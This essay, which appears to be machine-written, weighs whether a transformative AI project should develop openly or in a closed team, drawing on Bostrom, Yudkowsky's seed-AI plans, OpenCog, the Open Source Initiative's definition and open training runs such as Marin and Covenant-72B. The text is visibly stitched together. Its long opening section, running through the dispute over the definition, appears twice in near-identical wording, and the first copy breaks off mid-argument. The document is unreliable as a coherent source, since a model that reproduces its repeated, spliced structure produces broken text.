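# Should a transformative AI project be open source from the start or kept in a small closed team?

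## The choice and what "open" means

Some artificial intelligence projects publish their code, let anyone copy and change it, and accept contributions from strangers, while others keep their code and methods inside a small group. For most software, this choice is a matter of business and habit. It matters more when the builders think their system could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Openness may bring them help and scrutiny, but it also makes the system available to anyone, including people with bad aims or too little care.

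Any AI with effects on that scale is called transformative AI, however it works inside. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower term for an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. An AGI would very probably be transformative, but a system that could only do scientific research might be too. Around 2000, writers on the subject mostly had in mind a seed AI, a program that starts below human ability and repeatedly improves its own design. Nearly all the value of a seed AI would lie in its design, so anyone with a copy of the code might have everything that mattered.

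Suppose ten people have such a design. Parts of it run, and a learning component has done well in small tests, but the team has not settled how the system will represent its goals, and nobody has tried the whole system together. The team is in early development, the period before a system is finished and tested, when its builders are still deciding on the basic design. One member wants to put the code on a public site now. Outsiders might catch mistakes while they are easy to fix, they could help with the work, and any small group would find it harder to keep a public system for itself. A colleague answers that outsiders might also finish the system first and run it without the safeguards, and that the team would lose its say over what the system becomes. Both could be right about these effects and still disagree about whether to publish the code.

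People have had this argument several times. It came up around 2000 at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded to build a safe seed AI. Yudkowsky first planned to build it in the open, then dropped the plan. The argument came back between 2008 and 2012, after Ben Goertzel and colleagues launched OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at AGI. It reached a much larger public in 2015 with the founding of OpenAI, whose co-founder Elon Musk wanted to "empower as many people as possible to have AI" as a defence against misuse. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) and knew of no earlier academic work that addressed it directly. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided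 against one.

### What a project can open

Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree, though much of the debate treats it as all or nothing. He listed the things a project might share: source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, knowledge of capabilities, and goals. Even the most open laboratories of 2017 were far from fully open. Bostrom pointed out that they could have put always-on webcams and microphones in their offices, so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings and even join in.

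The list leaves out weights, which a present-day reader would expect to see. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Training a large model takes a lot of expensive computing, and the weights are the result. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that anyone who can download the weights gets a model without needing the resources to develop one from scratch. Weights therefore play much of the role for a large language model that code played for a seed AI.

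| What a project can open | What outsiders gain | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A program they can read, run and change | Good in the near term; may tighten a race near the end |
| Scientific ideas and methods | Enough to write a version of their own | The same as for code |
| Training data | The means to retrain a model or trace its behaviour | Close to code, with privacy as an added problem |
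| Weights | A working model without the cost of training | Not on the list |
| Safety techniques | Ways to control their own systems, and a chance to improve the methods | Good, if little else leaks out with them |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Warning of what is coming | Mixed: helps society prepare, may spur rivals |
| Goals, plans and governance | Grounds for judging whether to trust the project | Generally welcome |

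The team of ten therefore faces seven decisions, some of them linked. It could publish its goals and test results tomorrow and keep its code private for years. Safety techniques are harder to separate, because a full account of how to control a system will often reveal how the system works. This is why Bostrom's approval of openness about safety techniques is conditional. The condition is most restrictive if the control method depends on the details of one particular design, since the team then cannot explain the method without explaining the design.

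### A finished product and open development

The table leaves out timing. A team can publish a system when it is finished, or it can let outsiders follow and contribute during the work. Only the second is open development. Bostrom usually uses "openness" in this sense, to mean releasing code and ideas "continuously and as promptly as is practicable". People who receive a finished system can use it and alter their own copies, but the original builders have already made the basic choices. In open development, outsiders see those choices while there is still time to object. Rivals also see them, along with failed experiments they would otherwise have spent months on.

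Linux, the kernel at the centre of many operating systems, is open in both senses. Linus Torvalds put an early version online in 1991, when it could do very little, and programmers around the world have worked on it in public ever since. It is also a simple case, because there is only source code to share. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative contrasts the kernel with AI because humans wrote it, developers can read and modify it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the running program from the source. A large language model acquires its behaviour in training, in ways its makers often cannot predict or explain, and even they have trouble repeating the process. Publishing a model's code therefore gives away much less than publishing the Linux code did.

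If a developer releases only a model's weights, anyone with adequate hardware can download the model, run it and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. They can't see the original training data or the reasons for the developer's choices, and they had no part in the work before release. CSET calls a model "open" if its weights are available, and "open source" only if its terms meet the stricter criteria that apply to software. By that usage, Meta's Llama 2 was open but not open source.

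A fully documented model gives outsiders far more. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a nonprofit that released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025, with 7 and 32 billion parameters (weights). Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement says the release included the training data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of training. Researchers can use these to trace a model's reasoning back to the data and training decisions behind it. In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five small models whose checkpoints let a researcher go back to an intermediate stage and try a different recipe from there, which final weights alone do not allow. Even so, someone who first learns of a project from its documented release can see how the builders made a decision but can no longer change it.

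Marin, a project that began at Stanford University in 2024, goes further by sharing its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time and inviting anyone to contribute. In August 2026 the team began training a model of 535 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. According to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), the architecture, data and predicted training result were all on a public site during the run. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) reported that the team had based its forecast of the model's score on runs 300 times smaller and expected pretraining, the first phase of training, to end on December 1. Pretraining finished on November 5, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

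So a large model can be developed in the open. Strangers could watch Marin's unfinished model for more than two months. This is weaker evidence about the team of ten, because they don't yet know whether the design of their half-built seed AI works at all. Marin's builders had already settled the architecture and tested their recipe on smaller models, and Hall wrote in September that the run was going "almost boringly well", in line with their predictions.

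At the other extreme, a project could publish its goals, its safety plans and the names of the people who can overrule its director, but keep everything technical secret. Most people would call this project closed, although it is open about the things that Bostrom thought it generally good to be open about. Its weakness is that outsiders could read the promises but would have no code or test results to check them against.

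### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under version 1.0, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

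Most of the dispute over the Open Source Initiative's definition has been about whether developers may describe training data instead of releasing it. The definition's requirements depend on what developers can legally share. They must share data that they are free to pass on. They must say where to get data that is publicly available or that others can obtain or buy. They must describe data that they cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail for a hospital, for example, to assemble a matching set from its own patients. When volunteers tried the definition on existing models, Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms.

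Within days, Bradley Kühn (2024) made the main objection in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*. Kühn argued that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a system without its training data, and that a system nobody can reproduce should not be called open source. Kühn also charged that the drafters had made the requirements lenient so that existing systems could meet them. The Open Source Initiative replied that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche trained only on open data and exclude fields such as medicine. It also argued that the law often permits developers to train on material they may not share.

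On the narrow point about reproduction Kühn seems to me to be plainly right.

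## The choice and what "open" means

Some AI projects publish their code, let anyone copy and change it, and accept contributions from strangers. Others keep their code and methods within a small group. For most software, this choice is a matter of business and habit. The choice matters more when the builders think their system could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Openness may bring them help and scrutiny, but it also makes the system available to anyone who wants it, including malicious or careless people.

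AI with effects on that scale is called transformative AI, however it works inside. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower term for an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. An AGI would very probably be transformative, but a system that could only do scientific research might be too. Around 2000, writers on the subject mostly had in mind a seed AI, a program that starts below human ability and repeatedly improves its own design. Nearly all the value of a seed AI would lie in its design, so an outsider with a copy of the code might have everything that mattered.

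Suppose ten people have such a design. Parts of it run, and a learning component has done well in small tests, but the team has not settled how the system will represent its goals, and nobody has tried the whole thing together. The team is in early development, the period before release when the builders are still deciding on the basic design. One member wants to put the code on a public site now, because outsiders might catch mistakes while they are easy to fix, the team could use the extra hands, and any small group would find it harder to keep a public system for itself. A colleague answers that outsiders might also finish the system first and run it without safeguards, and that the team would lose its say over what the system becomes. Both could be right about the facts and still disagree about what to do.

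People have had this argument several times. It came up around 2000 at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded to build a safe seed AI. Yudkowsky first planned to develop it in the open, then changed his mind. The argument returned between 2008 and 2012, after Ben Goertzel and colleagues launched OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at AGI. It reached a much larger public when OpenAI was founded in 2015. Elon Musk, one of the founders, wanted to "empower as many people as possible to have AI" as a defence against misuse. Soon afterwards the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), and he knew of no earlier academic work that had done so directly. By 2026 the argument had reached governments. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government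 debated a ban on open models that summer and decided against one.

### What a project can open

Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree, though much of the debate treats it as a single yes-or-no choice. He listed the things a project might share: source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, knowledge of capabilities, and goals. Even the most open laboratories of the time were far from fully open. Bostrom pointed out that they could have put always-on webcams and microphones in their offices, so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings and even join in.

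The list omits weights, which a present-day reader would expect it to include. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and then uses to turn an input into an output. Training a large model takes a great deal of expensive computing. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that anyone who can download the weights gets a model without needing the resources to develop one from scratch. The weights of a large language model therefore play much of the role that code played for a seed AI.

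| What a project can open | What outsiders gain | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A program they can read, run and change | Good in the near term; may tighten a race near the end |
| Scientific ideas and methods | Enough to write a version of their own | The same as for code |
| Training data | The means to retrain a model or trace its behaviour | Close to code, with privacy as an added problem |
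| Weights | A working model without the cost of training | Not on the list |
| Safety techniques | Ways to control their own systems, and a chance to improve the methods | Good, if little else leaks out with them |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Warning of what is coming | Mixed: helps society prepare, may spur rivals |
| Goals, plans and governance | Grounds for judging whether to trust the project | Generally welcome |

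The team of ten therefore faces seven decisions, some of them linked. It could publish its goals and test results tomorrow and keep its code private for years. Safety techniques are harder to separate, because a full account of how to control a system will often reveal how the system works. This is why Bostrom's approval of sharing them is conditional. The condition is most restrictive if the control method depends on the details of one particular design, since the team then cannot explain the method without explaining the design.

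### A finished product and open development

The table leaves out timing. A team can publish a system when it is finished, or it can practise open development, letting outsiders follow and contribute during the work. Bostrom usually uses "openness" to mean open development, with code and ideas released "continuously and as promptly as is practicable". People who receive a finished system can use it and alter their own copies, but the original builders have already made the basic choices. In open development, outsiders see those choices while there is still time to object. Rivals see them too, and they also learn of failed experiments that they might otherwise have spent months repeating.

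Linux, the kernel of many operating systems, is open in both senses. Linus Torvalds put an early version online in 1991, when it could do very little, and programmers around the world have worked on it in public ever since. It is a simple case because the source code is nearly all there is to share. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, contrasts AI with the kernel, which humans wrote, developers can read and modify, and anyone can reliably rebuild from its source code. A large language model acquires its behaviour in training, in ways its makers often cannot predict or explain, and even they have trouble repeating the process. Publishing the code of such a model therefore shares much less than publishing the code of Linux did.

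If a developer releases only a model's weights, anyone with adequate hardware can download the model, run it and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). They can't see the data it was originally trained on or why the developer made particular choices, and they had no part in the work before release. CSET calls a model "open" when its weights are available, and reserves "open source" for models whose terms meet the stricter criteria that apply to software. By these definitions, Meta's Llama 2 was open but not open source.

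A fully documented model gives outsiders far more. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025, with 7 and 32 billion parameters (weights). According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the release included the training data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different stages of training). Researchers can use these to trace a model's reasoning back to the data and training decisions behind it. In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five small models whose checkpoints let researchers return to an intermediate stage and try a different training recipe from there, which final weights alone do not allow. Even so, people who first see a model when it is released can learn how its builders made a decision but are too late to change it.

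Marin, a project that began at Stanford University in 2024, goes further by sharing its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time and inviting anyone to contribute. In August 2026 the team began training a model of 535 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. Hall (2026) reported in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the architecture, the data and the predicted training result were all on a public site during the run. Open Athena, in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), said that the team had based its forecast of the model's score on runs 300 times smaller, and expected pretraining, the main phase of training, to end on December 1. Dial (2026) reported in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that it ended on November 5.

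So a large unfinished model can be developed in the open, and strangers could watch this one for more than two months. Marin's run is weaker evidence about the team of ten, because Marin's builders had already tested their methods on smaller models. Hall wrote in September that the run was going "almost boringly well", in line with its builders' predictions. The ten people with half a seed AI don't yet know whether their design works at all.

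At the other extreme, a project could publish its goals, its safety plans and the names of the people who can overrule its director, but keep everything technical secret. Most people would call this project closed, yet it is open about the things Bostrom thought it generally good to be open about. However, outsiders would have no code or test results to check its promises against.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

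In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. Under version 1.0, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

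Much of the dispute has been about whether developers can describe their training data instead of releasing it. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, the answer depends on what the law allows. Developers must share data that they are free to pass on. For data that is publicly available, or that others can obtain or buy, they must say where to get it. They must describe data that they cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a matching set from its own patients. When volunteers tried the definition on existing models, Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms.

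The main objection, which Bradley Kühn (2024) made within days in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, is that without the training data, the public cannot reproduce the scientific process that produced the system. Kühn also accused the drafters of setting weak requirements so that existing systems could meet them. The Open Source Initiative holds that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained only on open data. The requirement would exclude fields such as medicine, and the law often permits developers to train on material they may not share.

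Kühn is right on the narrow point about reproduction. However well a hospital describes its records, an outsider who trains on different records gets a different model, and the definition relies on the words "substantially equivalent" to allow for the difference. What should follow from this is less clear. Kühn admitted that finding the right line might take a decade, and said the document should have been published as a set of recommendations until then. FOSS Force (2025) reported that two other prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, remained unpersuaded a year later. The definition was still at version 1.0 in September 2026, when the organisation published *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) in support of calls for more open American models.

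For a team deciding what to publish, the points on which the two sides agree may matter more than their dispute. Neither side accepts weights alone as open source. A developer also cannot meet the definition while forbidding dangerous uses, because the freedom to use the system extends to any purpose. The Open Source Initiative treats safety as a separate matter for regulators and developers. A team may publish its code under a licence that bans harmful use, but the system will not be open source, and the people the team fears most may ignore the licence.

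### Who is open in late 2026

Bostrom wrote in 2017 that most leading developers worked with a high, though not maximal, degree of openness, but this is no longer true. *The World Is Something We Make* (Recht, 2026) dates the shift towards closed development, which OpenAI also made, to the rise of large language models. In an October 2026 lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) sorted developers by what they release. Outsiders can reach Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models only through an interface to the company's own computers. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu publish weights, as Meta has with Llama. Ai2, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Marin also publish data and code, while Nvidia releases much but not all of its data. Some companies have both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, and Google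 publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not of Gemini. Mozilla reported that on September 1, 2026, the four highest-ranked models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open. It also examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires. Among the strongest models, therefore, "open" nearly always means open weights.

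### Why a release is final

A closed team can still publish later, but a team that has published cannot take the system back, because copies are easy to make and soon end up on machines it does not control. The team can delete its own page and stop work on later versions, but the copies will still run. CSET writes, "Once opened, a model cannot later be closed or effectively contained." Companies that favour release accept this too. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes the weights of its Inkling models, describes release as irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

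Bostrom pointed out in a footnote that if going from closed to open is easier than going back, a project that starts open gives up the valuable option of deciding later. To see when waiting is better, let *p* be the probability that publishing turns out well, *B* the benefit if it does, and *H* the harm if it turns out badly. Publishing now has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. If the team instead waits until it knows which case it is in, publishes only in the good one, and loses a fraction *d* of the benefit through the delay, the expected value is *p*(1 − *d*)*B*. Waiting is therefore better whenever (1 − *p*)*H* is greater than *pdB*.

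Even a team that is 90% sure publication would be good should sometimes wait. If the possible harm is only as large as the possible benefit, the team should wait when delay would lose less than a ninth of the benefit, and otherwise publish. If the harm would be ten times the benefit, it should wait however much of the benefit delay would lose.

The calculation assumes that the team will learn something by waiting, keep its secret in the meantime, and then honour its promise to share. A real team might not do all three. Bostrom was troubled by the last assumption. One of the main reasons to favour openness is the hope that no small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and a policy the team can reverse is not a credible commitment to share. For people outside the team, the main appeal of a release can be that it is irreversible.

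A project can publish its early work and close later, though it can't take back what it has already released. Bostrom thought this approach could capture the near-term gains with little long-term downside, provided that advanced AI was still far enough off for the early ideas to have spread anyway. That reasoning applies better to a general method than to a seed AI, where the early code might be most of what a rival needs.

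And *d* may be large for an unfinished design, because advice on a basic design loses most of its value once the builders have settled it. A finished model released a year late, by comparison, is still useful, if a little dated. How much a team loses by waiting therefore depends on how much outsiders could have contributed to the half-built system.

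## Whether an unfinished AI design can be built by an open community

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) thought that outsiders could contribute most of the work of building a seed AI. *The Plan to Singularity* laid out a route to one by 2010, a date he chose because he feared that nanotechnology might destroy humanity if a smarter-than-human AI did not arrive first. He doubted that a private team could move that fast and wrote that "it'll take an industry."

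### The plan for an open start

The plan rested on Yudkowsky's expectation that a mind would need a huge amount of original programming and design. He rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. A team working alone would spend its whole budget on a few basic algorithms and the tools for writing them. Each good new idea adds to the work of the same few people in such a team, while in an open project a good enough idea attracts programmers who want to work on it, some of whom bring ideas of their own.

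Yudkowsky wanted the early releases to be useful to businesses so that the project would not have to rely on enthusiasm. Volunteers would help write a shared core for reasoning, called Aicore, which he compared to the protocols underneath the Web. Companies would add modules for particular jobs, such as analysing cash flow or finding bugs. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that made software noticeably cheaper to write could support an industry. Firms in that industry would then have a reason to improve the core, and copies of the system could share whatever they learned.

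An open community can build an unfinished AI design only if the design can be divided into separate parts. Yudkowsky wrote that he could open the core because he was treating it as infrastructure, which he could do because his theory divided the mind into separate modules. An AI built on one simple algorithm would have no such division between the architecture and its contents, and he thought that kind of AI was a mistake.

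Even in this plan, he described the final seed AI, which he named Elisson, as a challenge "possibly requiring a centralized effort". The earlier steps were meant to build up the tools, money and trained people that Elisson would need. When Elisson looked ready, the Singularity Institute would quietly rent the best supercomputer it could find.

The Institute was founded in July 2000, and Yudkowsky soon added a note to the plan that withdrew much of it. The Institute no longer intended to use open-source development. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed. If it turned out to be harder, the open plan would still be a valid fallback. He did not mention misuse. By this reasoning, a project should be open when it needs more labour than it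 can pay for.

### Yudkowsky's three reasons and Raymond's conditions

In July 2001, a developer who signed as "Reason" asked on a mailing list why the Singularity Institute had no project on SourceForge, a popular site for open-source code, where ten or twenty people could contribute part-time. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: question for the singularity institute people* that the Institute might open-source some of its tools, but that the AI itself was the wrong kind of project for open source. He gave three reasons and said he had learned this from reading Eric S. Raymond.

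Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, first presented in 1997, was the best-known account of why Linux had worked. It contrasts software that a small group builds in seclusion, like a cathedral, with software that a crowd builds in public, like a bazaar. It is famous for the claim that many readers make bugs easy to find, and Yudkowsky had cited it in 1999 in favour of openness. Its section on what a project needs before it can go public bears directly on the three reasons.

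Yudkowsky's first reason was that open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix. Raymond agreed, writing in *Necessary Preconditions for the Bazaar Style* that a crowd can test, debug and improve a program but would find it very hard to originate one. Neither he nor Torvalds had tried. Torvalds took his design from Unix, and Raymond based his mail program, fetchmail, on an older one. Raymond also doubted that Linux would have been as stable if Torvalds had also been attempting fundamental innovations. A seed AI is a fundamental innovation, with no earlier working system to copy.

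In *On Originality and the Bazaar*, Raymond argued that every project starts from one good idea in one person's head, and that neither closed teams nor the bazaar can produce such ideas on demand, though the bazaar at least lets that person find collaborators quickly. He did not conclude that closed teams are better at inventing things. He would presumably advise the team of ten to settle the basic design first and then open it, which is a much weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's.

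The second reason was that nobody joins a project without running code that does something impressive, and a general intelligence might need an enormous amount of code before it did anything at all. Raymond asked for less, only "a plausible promise". The program can be crude, buggy and incomplete, but it has to run and convince other developers that it could become something good in the foreseeable future. Yudkowsky had accepted much the same condition in the 1999 plan, where he allowed two to three years before Aicore would be worth showing. The team of ten partly meets Raymond's condition because it has one component that runs, but any promise it made now about the complete system would be a guess.

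Yudkowsky's third reason was that open source suits people who work apart in rough synchronisation, while an AI in its early phases would need a very tightly knit team. Raymond's essay seems to contradict him. Raymond had believed that software above a certain complexity, such as an operating system, needed a small group working in isolation, but Linux changed his mind. So complexity alone doesn't show that a project needs a tight team. But the people who wrote Linux could work apart partly because Unix had already settled what the parts of such a system are and how they fit together. Until that is settled, a change to one part can make a month of someone else's work useless, so the people involved have to talk all the time. The need for a tight team should therefore ease as the design settles.

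Reason (2001), a developer on the mailing list, proposed that "well understood" need only mean that the top level of the specification is mostly complete, because a project can then keep dividing the work until the pieces are small enough to code. Under this proposal, a tight team would define the components, write the framework that connects them, and publish it. Developers would then come to fill the gaps. In every project Reason had encountered, at least 80% of the programming time went to finishing things already specified and prototyped, and Reason asked why an AI should be any different.

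Yudkowsky answered that a mind was probably a bit more complicated than that. He expected the work to demand deep understanding and continuous creativity from everyone on the team, and he expected the problem to grow as they tried to solve it. If some part could be separated from the rest by a clean interface, a part-time volunteer could write it, but a closed project could use such volunteers too.

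Work can be divided among volunteers without being published, so Reason's argument supports having volunteers more than it supports having open code. But a closed project has to find its volunteers and decide whom to trust, while an open one can wait for strangers to join. The rest of the disagreement is about how much work remains once the design is fixed. Reason took the 80% figure from ordinary software, Yudkowsky had no figure, and neither had seen anyone build a general AI.

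### The system's upbringing

A learning system can also be at an early stage after its builders have finished the code, because it still has hardly any experience. What people teach it in that period may shape how it behaves later, so the choice between open and closed also decides who teaches it.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that anyone could guarantee a safe AGI and looked for ways to improve the odds. One was to give the system rich ethical teaching suited to what it can understand at each stage. For example, a system that has not learned to share with its peers will learn little from a lecture on the nature of justice. Teachers should follow their own principles where the system can watch them, and explain why they approve or disapprove of what it does. In their work with OpenCog, Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human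 players in a game world act as teachers.

Goertzel and Pitt also suggested keeping the first rounds of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They thought a system that reprogrammed itself in isolation was more likely to veer off unpredictably, so they wanted builders to give it a strong motivation to consult others before changing itself.

Goertzel and Pitt saw an advantage in having many people teach an AGI. It could control characters in online worlds and learn from a wide variety of people in parallel, perhaps giving more weight to those whom other players seek out again. This would dilute the peculiarities of any one teacher. Ten people who have spent years on the same project would dilute them less, because they probably share quite a few. But teaching by a crowd depends on the crowd behaving well. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from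 the Twitter users who talked to it. Within a day they had it posting racist abuse, and Microsoft shut it down. Tay lacked the staged instruction that Goertzel and Pitt recommended, but somebody has to choose each stage's lesson, and a small group can do that more easily than a crowd.

Slow self-improvement is harder to reconcile with open code. A closed team can refuse to start the next round until people have examined the last one. An open project can do this only with its own copy, and anyone else can run another copy as fast as their hardware allows, with no teachers. The AI's motivation to consult people doesn't help much, because anyone with the code can remove it.

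The best arrangement by Goertzel and Pitt's own criteria may be to let thousands of people talk to the system but give only a few access to its code. The drawback is that the outside teachers could not look inside the system to see what their lessons had done.

SingularityNET, the organisation that Goertzel founded, has run two agents for months on Hyperon, OpenCog's successor. Max has worked with about 60 AGI researchers since February 2026, and Oma has been active since April in an open community of more than 8,000 people. Each keeps its own memory, and SingularityNET publishes records of both, so an outsider could compare how they turned out. The comparison would be rough, because the agents started at different times and both rely partly on a language model whose behaviour would mostly have been set before either agent interacted with anyone.

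### What became of OpenCog

OpenCog is the closest real case to the team of ten, because its founders opened an unfinished AGI design to everyone. Goertzel and his colleagues had built the Novamente Cognition Engine, in which separate processes for logic, learning and attention all worked on a central store of knowledge called the Atomspace. In 2008 they published large parts of it as OpenCog. OpenCog was close to what Reason had asked for seven years earlier, which was a framework in code with places for other people's components.

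In *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), Goertzel says that OpenCog had "pretty much failed" to create a large community, though it had attracted a few brilliant developers and some practical applications had used the software. His explanations are that OpenCog was never easy to use, that it had no simple demonstrations for newcomers to build on, and that AGI was unpopular until recently. The first two are failures to meet Raymond's condition, because OpenCog ran but too few people believed they could soon do something exciting with it.

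The history of one component supports Yudkowsky's warning that the problem would expand. Linas Vepstas contributed a pattern matcher, which searches the Atomspace for structures of a given shape. It was valuable, but over time it outgrew its role in the framework and became a programming system in its own right. By about 2020 the developers had decided that OpenCog was too slow and too hard to use, and some of them began to redesign it almost from scratch as Hyperon. In Hyperon, the people in charge of the whole design had to cut the matcher back to plain matching and move the program logic into a new language, MeTTa.

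Goertzel and colleagues did the redesign as a small group and admit that the work went on "in a somewhat insular manner", although the code was public. They believed in open development and had practised it for more than a decade, but they worked as a tight team when the basic design was unsettled again. Yudkowsky had predicted this for the early phases. This is only one project, and it never had much money, but it is hard to attribute the insularity to a preference for secrecy.

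The group planned to release an alpha (early test) version around the end of March 2024 and then to recruit outside developers in earnest. The ASI Alliance, to which SingularityNET belongs, announced the release at a conference in Lisbon in November 2025, about twenty months late. The alpha includes fast versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa. It handles sparse, pattern-heavy tasks quickly, but denser workloads will need later modules. Sandra (2025), a user of the project's forum, got the quick answer "not yet" after asking whether the framework could run on the blockchain network that the Alliance had announced alongside it.

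OpenCog's record shows that publishing a half-finished design brings far less help than the 1999 plan assumed, at least when the design is difficult and there is little to show newcomers. It does not show that openness kept OpenCog from reaching AGI, since closed teams with comparable designs have not reached it either.

### Language models built in the open

Open projects have done much better with language models, for which the basic recipe is public knowledge. In 2021 and 2022, BigScience, a research workshop coordinated by the company Hugging Face, brought together more than 1,000 researchers to make BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covered 46 human languages. The researchers split into working groups on topics such as data, architecture and licensing. BigScience had no trouble finding people, but it could not have trained BLOOM without Jean Zay, a French state-owned supercomputer,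 where the training ran for nearly four months on 384 specialised processors (GPUs).

OLMo came from a more conventional team. Ai2's researchers and their partners designed the first version, released in 2024. Marin's builders let outsiders contribute earlier, but they also started from a well-tested recipe. Both projects fit Yudkowsky's first reason rather well, because their builders already had a known design to follow, roughly as Torvalds had Unix when he started Linux.

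Some newer projects train a model on volunteers' computers. Machines training one model together have to exchange updates to keep their copies in agreement, and home connections are far slower than those in data centres. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with ordinary methods a single exchange over a home connection would take tens of minutes, while a data centre completes a whole training step in under a second. Volunteers also switch their machines off without warning, which would crash a normal training run. The solution is to exchange updates less often, compress them heavily, and let the run continue when machines drop out.

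In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train a model of 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trained for 20 minutes at a time, then sent an update compressed more than 146-fold, which kept communication to about 70 seconds per round. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with about 17 in a typical round. A program called Gauntlet scored the updates, largely by checking whether they improved the model's predictions, then chose which ones to use and rewarded their senders.

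Covenant-72B was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6% against 84.3%, but it was trained on only about half as much text. Lidin and colleagues point out that differences in data and training methods make the comparison inexact. Covenant-72B was still far better than earlier models of this kind. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that a group of approved participants trained over the internet, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would get.

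Taking part in Covenant-72B required at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. By contrast, Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, plus a few owned by the company Pluralis Research. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63% as efficient as training in a data centre, and the model's predictions were nearly as good as those of a reference model trained centrally.

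The table compares the size of these projects. Its last column is a rough estimate of total arithmetic operations, calculated by multiplying the parameters in use by the number of tokens and by six, the usual number of operations per parameter per token. Marin uses only about 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token.

| Model | Who took part | Parameters | Tokens | Training computation (10²³ operations) |
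|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | More than 1,000 researchers | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 |
| OLMo 7B, 2024 | Ai2 and its partners | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | At least 70 owners of large GPU servers | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 330 contributed machines | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 0.26 |
| Marin 535B, 2026 | A core team, with anyone free to join in | 535 billion | 18 trillion | 25 |

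Marin's run used about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B and nearly a hundred times as much as Pluralis-8B. Companies had been training models with more computation than the volunteers long before. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 16,384 GPUs. A typical round of Covenant-72B used the equivalent of about 135 GPUs, though they were newer and faster.

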